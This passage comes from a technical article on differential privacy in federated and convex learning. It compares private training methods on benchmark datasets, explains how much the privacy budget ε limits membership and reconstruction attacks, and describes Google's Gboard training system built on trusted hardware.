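min{m, m² ln κ/(κ²d)}

records would without privacy. In the example, 10,000 records count as about 3,500. The bound has the same form as the errors in the table, apart from logarithmic factors. It assumes that hospitals use fresh records in every round, though, and FedSGD and FedHybrid reuse theirs. According to Auddy and colleagues, fresh records would increase the error of their methods by a factor equal to the number of rounds. The two results therefore do not quite establish that the methods are near-optimal.

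### Experiments with the four methods

Auddy and colleagues compared four algorithms in simulations of logistic regression, each repeated 100 times. FedSGD ran for 50 rounds, FedHybrid took 30 local steps followed by 20 rounds, FedAvg ran two rounds of 50 local steps, and FedNewton took 50 local steps and one Newton step. With 60 to 140 participants holding about 400 records each, FedNewton had the lowest error, followed by FedHybrid, FedSGD and FedAvg. When a fixed total of 20,000 records was divided among more participants, the error of FedAvg rose sharply and the other three stayed fairly stable, as the theory predicts.

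As the number of steps increased, the error first fell because the models got closer to the optimum, then rose because each step needed more noise. At κ = 1/2, it rose well above the non-private error after about 100 steps.

A test on real data split the 70,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset among 80 participants and trained a logistic regression with 784 features to tell odd digits from even ones. FedNewton had a higher median score than every other method, including the non-private ones. Privacy noise cannot explain an improvement over non-private training, so the ranking probably reflects how close each method had come to the optimum. The theorem for FedNewton also does not cover this experiment, since it would allow only about 20 participants here, ignoring constants.

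Raising κ from 1/6 to 1/2 made little difference to the scores. Both settings give weak privacy, with ε of about 63 and 17 respectively at δ = 10⁻¹², by the tail bound for the Gaussian mechanism. The participants in the simulations also chose the clipping threshold from their data without adding noise, and Auddy and colleagues do not account for this leak in their privacy guarantee.

The last experiments trained small neural networks, which the theory does not cover, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs. A tenth of the participants took part in each round, with κ = 1/2. FedNewton applied its Newton step only to the last layer and alternated it with FedAvg. With 100 participants and few images each, FedAvg and FedNewton were the most accurate. On CIFAR-10, FedSGD was more accurate than both once participants had about 500 images each, but it ran for extra rounds so that all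 methods used the same amount of computation. Splitting the full training set among 1,000 participants instead of 100 made every method less accurate.

### When more bits stop helping

Compression and privacy both add error. Once the compression error is smaller than the privacy error, longer messages have almost no effect.

The calculation is simplest for a single mean. Suppose N people each hold one vector of length at most 1 and trust the server. Each sends b randomly chosen coordinates out of d, at one bit each. The squared error from the missing coordinates is of order d/(Nb), and the squared privacy error is of order d/(ε²N²). They are equal at

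b = ε²N.

*Privacy Amplification via Compression* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2023) proves that about this many bits are enough for ε up to 1, apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 people and a million parameters, each person needs to send about 1,000 bits at ε = 1 and 10 bits at ε = 0.1, instead of a million. Sending fewer coordinates makes the mean more sensitive to each person, which would normally require more noise. Choosing the coordinates at random compensates for this, provided the choice stays hidden from whoever sees the released mean.

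With secure aggregation the saving is much smaller, because the server can add up the messages only if everybody sends the same coordinates. The best known scheme needs about ε²N² bits per person. In this example, that is the full million at ε = 1.

Under local privacy, even less communication is useful. Chen, Kairouz and Özgür (2020), in *Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Trilemma*, showed that with b bits per person the optimal squared error is of order

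d/(N · min{ε², ε, b}).

At ε = 1, each person needs to send only one bit. With a million people and 1,000 parameters, the typical error is 0.032, and longer messages don't reduce it. Reaching this accuracy requires combining compression and privacy carefully. In one scheme, people first spread the information in their vector evenly over its coordinates, then send a randomised answer about a few of them. Adding the noise first and compressing afterwards gives a squared error proportional to d², where d is the number of parameters, even if each method is optimal on its own. That error is too large to be useful in this example.

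For convex optimization with silo-level privacy, Salgia and colleagues combine their two lower bounds into one:

d/√(n · min{C, dmε²}).

Beyond dmε² bits, the privacy term is the larger one. For the 100 hospitals at ε = 0.1, that threshold is 100,000 bits, a tenth of d². At ε = 1 it is 10 million bits, which is more than d², so the hospitals would need all d² bits to reach the sampling error. But this formula leaves out the ln(1/δ) factor. When it is included, the privacy term at ε = 1 is 0.0017, and the lower bound requires only about 360,000 bits for an error of that size.

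CHARTER does not take advantage of this and sends about d² bits at every ε. Salgia and colleagues suggest combining noise and rounding in a single step, as Chen and colleagues do to estimate means. But their scheme for means uses at most one bit per coordinate, and cutting planes may need more precise gradients.

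## What experiments measure and what the privacy budget buys a person

The rates describe the worst case and leave out constants, so only experiments can show how much privacy worsens a model's performance on a particular dataset. Most experiments measure accuracy, the share of test records that a model classifies correctly, rather than excess risk. Excess risk can rise without accuracy falling, because a model that becomes less confident has a higher logistic loss but may still put every record in the right class.

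### Private logistic regression on thirteen datasets

*Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Iyengar, Near and colleagues, 2019) compared private training methods on nine public datasets and four from Uber. Its own method, a form of objective perturbation that adds a little extra noise to cover the solver's error, was the most accurate on most of the datasets. The table gives this method's results for two-class logistic regression at ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/n², trained on 80% of the records. The last column gives the central privacy term, √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn), computed for the training records with L = D = 1.

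| Dataset | Records | d | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber 3 | 18 million | 20 | 73.6% | 71.9% | 0.00002 |
| Uber 4 | 19 million | 70 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 0.00003 |
| Uber 2 | 18 million | 294 | 72.2% | 70.4% | 0.00007 |
| Uber 1 | 4 million | 23 | 75.3% | 75.4% | 0.00008 |
| KDDCup99 | 70,000 | 114 | 99.1% | 97.5% | 0.009 |
| Adult | 45,220 | 104 | 84.8% | 79.1% | 0.013 |
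| Synthetic-L | 10,000 | 20 | 94.9% | 83.1% | 0.024 |
| Real-sim | 72,309 | 20,958 | 93.3% | 73.1% | 0.12 |
| RCV1 | 50,000 | 47,236 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 0.25 |
| Gisette | 6,000 | 5,000 | 96.6% | 62.8% | 0.61 |
| Synthetic-H | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95.8% | 53.2% | 0.72 |

On the seven public datasets, the formula predicts the order of the accuracy losses exactly, from 1.6 percentage points on KDDCup99 to 42.6 on Synthetic-H. This is only rough support for the theory, because the datasets differ in much more than n and d. KDDCup99 and Adult have similar privacy terms, but Adult loses over three times as much accuracy. The classes in KDDCup99 are so well separated that somewhat wrong weights still classify them correctly.

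Accuracy can also make the loss from privacy look small. About three quarters of the people in Adult belong to the same income class, so a model that ignores its input would score about 75%. Logistic regression improves on this by 10 points without privacy but by only 4 with it. On Uber 1, the private model is more accurate than the ordinary one, and Iyengar and colleagues suggest that privacy noise may act as a regulariser. However, the difference is a few hundredths of a point, and the sampling error of an accuracy measured on 800,000 test records is about 0.05 points.

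Privacy reduces accuracy more on problems with more than two classes. Iyengar and colleagues trained one classifier per class and split the privacy budget equally among them. For the ten digits of MNIST, a total of ε = 1 left 0.1 for each classifier, and accuracy fell from 91.5% to 71.9%.

### Gaps that the formula does not predict

The privacy term is at least 100 times smaller for the Uber datasets than for KDDCup99, yet Uber 2 and Uber 3 still lose almost 2 points. Clipping is one likely reason. The private methods shortened long feature vectors to limit the slope of the loss, but the ordinary model did not, and the resulting bias does not shrink as n grows. The table also assumes D = 1, but the best weight vector may be much longer, which would raise the error in proportion.

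*Crowding Out the Noise* (2025) shows how much the clipping threshold affects accuracy. At ε = 1, private classifiers reached 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with a threshold of 0.44 and 29% with a threshold of 21.83. On MNIST, the smallest threshold, 0.08, gave the lowest accuracy, 81%, compared with 95% at 0.63. The thresholds came from gradient lengths in a training run without privacy, and a data holder could not use those lengths without weakening the privacy guarantee.

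Accuracy also improves more slowly with ε than the formula suggests. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (Redberg, Koskela and Wang, 2024) used some of the same datasets with a tighter privacy analysis and δ = 10⁻⁵. It compared objective perturbation with noisy gradient descent, both with and without counting the privacy budget used to choose a learning rate.

| Dataset | ε | Objective perturbation | Gradient descent, tuning not counted | Gradient descent, tuning counted |
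|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 90.1% | 93.9% | 77.3% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 94.5% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.4% | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.2% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.0% | 84.2% | 83.7% |

Raising ε from 0.1 to 1 divides the privacy term by ten. On Adult, objective perturbation's shortfall from its own result at ε = 8 falls only from 2.6 points to 0.8. On Synthetic-L it falls from 5.3 points to 0.8, which is closer to the predicted tenfold reduction.

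At ε = 0.1, objective perturbation is 7 points more accurate on Synthetic-L than it was in 2019. Some of this gain comes from the better analysis, but the newer guarantee is also weaker. Iyengar and colleagues used a δ of about 10⁻⁸ for this dataset and protected against the replacement of a record, whereas Redberg and colleagues protected against its addition or removal.

Redberg and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the standard privacy proof for objective perturbation. Earlier proofs had overlooked that the noise and the resulting minimiser depend on each other. For losses other than generalized linear models, the corrected guarantee weakens as d grows. Logistic regression is a generalized linear model, so the mistake does not affect the results above.

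### Was the tuning private?

Every tuning run uses the data, so choosing the best of many runs can reveal something about the records even if each run is private. The 2009 paper *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* already included a private tuning method, but many experiments do not account for this privacy loss.

For the results in the first table, for example, Iyengar and colleagues searched a grid of settings and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, so ε = 0.1 covers a single training run and not the search. They also tested a version with fixed settings. It lost at most 0.4 points more than the tuned version on Adult, KDDCup99 and the Uber datasets, but 4.3 points more on RCV1. They had chosen its clipping threshold after looking at results for all the datasets, so this version still depended partly on the data.

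In experiments by Redberg and colleagues, counting the learning-rate search against the privacy budget lowered the accuracy of noisy gradient descent on Synthetic-L by 16.5 points at ε = 0.1, but by only 0.3 points at ε = 8. Objective perturbation avoids this loss because its privacy guarantee is the same for any sufficiently accurate solution, whichever learning rate the solver used. Settings that do affect privacy, such as the regulariser, still have to be chosen without looking at the data.

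### Regression and classification across silos

Lowy and Razaviyayn tested their silo-level version of noisy gradient descent on deliberately heterogeneous data. They compared it against local training with averaging, as in FedAvg.

- **Handwritten digits.** Each of 25 silos held one odd and one even digit from MNIST, with 1,238 training images per silo and 50 features per image. The task was to tell odd from even. The private method beat local training without privacy once ε was at least 12.
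- **Medical costs.** The data covered 1,338 people and the model had 7 parameters. Sorting people by cost put the cheapest patients in one silo and the most expensive in another. At ε near 1, the typical error was 30–40% lower than from predicting the average cost for everyone. At ε near 3, privacy made little difference.
- **Obesity levels.** Each of seven silos held people from only one of seven obesity levels, 2,111 people in all. The private method beat private local training by 10–30% at every ε from 0.5 to 9, though over only three repetitions.

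For the digits, the silo-level formula with L = D = 1 gives a privacy term of 0.006 at ε = 0.75, about the same as the sampling term. If L were 1 in practice, ε could probably be set well below 12 without losing much accuracy, but real features are not scaled to make L equal to 1. In the obesity experiment L was 20, so the noise was 20 times as large as it would be with L = 1.

Lowy and Razaviyayn did all their tuning without privacy protection. They used the raw data to choose step sizes, clipping thresholds and the features for the digits, and they note that the true privacy loss is therefore higher than the ε in their plots.

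### Starting from public data

A network trained on public images can turn each private image into a short list of features. Training only a logistic regression on those features is a convex problem, so the convex rates apply, with d as the number of features rather than the number of weights in the network. Recent medical experiments trained whole networks, so they do not test these rates, but they indicate how much public data can help.

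*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares networks for reading chest X-rays by their AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. At ε ≤ 1, networks that started from random weights scored 50–53% on five datasets, while those that started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, scored 59–75%. Without privacy, networks that started from the ImageNet weights scored 76–88%.

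In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), a network that started from ImageNet weights scored 74.5% at ε = 1 and 88.8% without privacy. Fitting a new classifier to the private network's features raised its score to 82.5%, so the features contained information that its output layer was not using. However, fitting that classifier uses the data again, so the original ε covers the result only if this step is also private.

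### From ε to an attacker's success

Suppose a fair coin decides whether training uses your record or a stranger's. An attacker knows both records, all the other training records and the algorithm. After seeing the trained model, the attacker guesses which of the two records was used. This is a membership inference attack with the strongest possible attacker.

As with the hospital patient in the first section, the model can shift these even odds to at most e^ε to 1, leaving δ aside. With δ included, the attacker's accuracy is at most

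(e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

An attacker may care more about avoiding false accusations. An attacker who wrongly names your record 1% of the time can correctly name it with probability at most e^ε · 1% + δ, or 2.7% at ε = 1. The table gives both limits for δ = 10⁻¹², first for any algorithm that satisfies the definition and then for the Gaussian mechanism with the noise formula from the first section.

| ε | Accuracy, any algorithm | Detection at 1% false alarms, any algorithm | Accuracy, Gaussian noise | Detection at 1% false alarms, Gaussian noise |
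|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 50.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 52.6% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 68% | 8.4% |

At ε = 0.1, the model is almost useless to the attacker. At ε = 8, the definition by itself guarantees very little, because even a survey in which people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 99.97% satisfies it.

Gaussian noise gives much better protection at the same ε because the privacy loss very rarely reaches ε. For ε = 8, the loss averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.95 and exceeds 8 with probability below 10⁻¹², so a typical output reveals far less than one would expect from ε = 8.

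### One bound for three kinds of attack

Learning that a record was in the data is often less harmful than learning what it contains. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula to bound the success of three attacks on a record's contents. In re-identification, which the paper treats as singling out, the attacker finds a description that fits only the target's record. In attribute inference, the attacker guesses a missing fact, such as a diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the record exactly or approximately.

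The bound uses the trade-off curve f of the algorithm. For a membership attack with a false alarm rate of a, f(a) is the lowest possible rate of missed participants. If b is the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the model, then

success ≤ 1 − f(b).

This follows from considering the same attack on a model trained without the target's record. That model contains no information about the target, so the attack succeeds with probability at most b. The trade-off curve limits how much adding the target's record can raise the probability of any event that depends on the output, such as the attack succeeding.

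If an attacker has a 0.01% chance of guessing a fact correctly before seeing an algorithm's output, and the algorithm uses Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻¹², seeing the output raises that chance to at most 0.28%. The increase is under 0.3 percentage points, but the guess becomes up to 28 times as likely to be right. Kulynych and colleagues measure risk by the difference between the two probabilities, which can make a large relative increase look small.

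For the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard conversion from ε allows an attack's success to rise by more than 99 percentage points. An earlier, finer method lowers that limit to 73 points, and the new bound lowers it to 52. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, by the European health-data project SYNTHIA, mentions a case where the limit falls from 99% to 26%.

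Tighter bounds also allow less noise. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences while keeping the increase in reconstruction risk below 15 points. With the tighter bound, they needed less noise to stay within that limit, and this alone raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

These gains depend on knowing the whole trade-off curve. Someone who is told only ε and δ must assume the worst algorithm consistent with those values, as in the middle columns of the table above. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that an organisation could make a release look safer by choosing a b that assumes the attacker knows too little. The bound covers only the protected unit, which may be a document rather than a person.

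### A deployed keyboard model

Google trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on data from users' phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google now uses. The models have up to 10 million parameters and are not convex, so the accuracy rates for convex problems do not apply, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

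In the previous system, phones computed gradients and secure aggregation hid the individual contributions, but users could not check what the server did with the total. Now phones upload encrypted training data. The server can decrypt it only inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that hide a program's memory from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. Before uploading, each phone checks that the programs allowed to use its data appear in a public log, where outsiders can inspect the code.

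This is central privacy with hardware as the trusted party. Users have to trust the AMD or Intel hardware and the published code, rather than trusting the operator with raw data. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations.

The protected unit is everything one device contributes to a training run, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two units. The budget is stated as ρ = 0.215 rather than as an ε, using a variant of the definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy. For Gaussian noise, ρ is the average privacy loss from the first section. By the tail bound given there, ρ = 0.215 corresponds to ε ≈ 5.1 at δ = 10⁻¹². The previous production model had ρ = 0.641, or ε ≈ 9.1. In the membership game, an attacker's accuracy is at most about 63% for ρ = 0.215 and 71% for ρ = 0.641. Budgets add up across models,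 so three models with ρ = 0.215 trained on the same devices would together use about as much as the previous model.

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new English model matched the old one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration per model, so they had no search over settings to account for.

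Much of the improvement comes from scheduling. The old system had to use whichever phones were available, and one phone could take part up to eight times over 5,000 rounds. With all the uploads in storage, the new system can spread them evenly. An English model used 6,500 uploads from a pool of 11.8 million in each of 5,000 rounds. That is 32.5 million uses in total, so no phone took part more than three times. At ρ = 0.232, this reduced the required noise by almost half.

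The system does not yet benefit from random sampling, because the operator can see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding the selection by shuffling the uploads or requesting more than each round needs.
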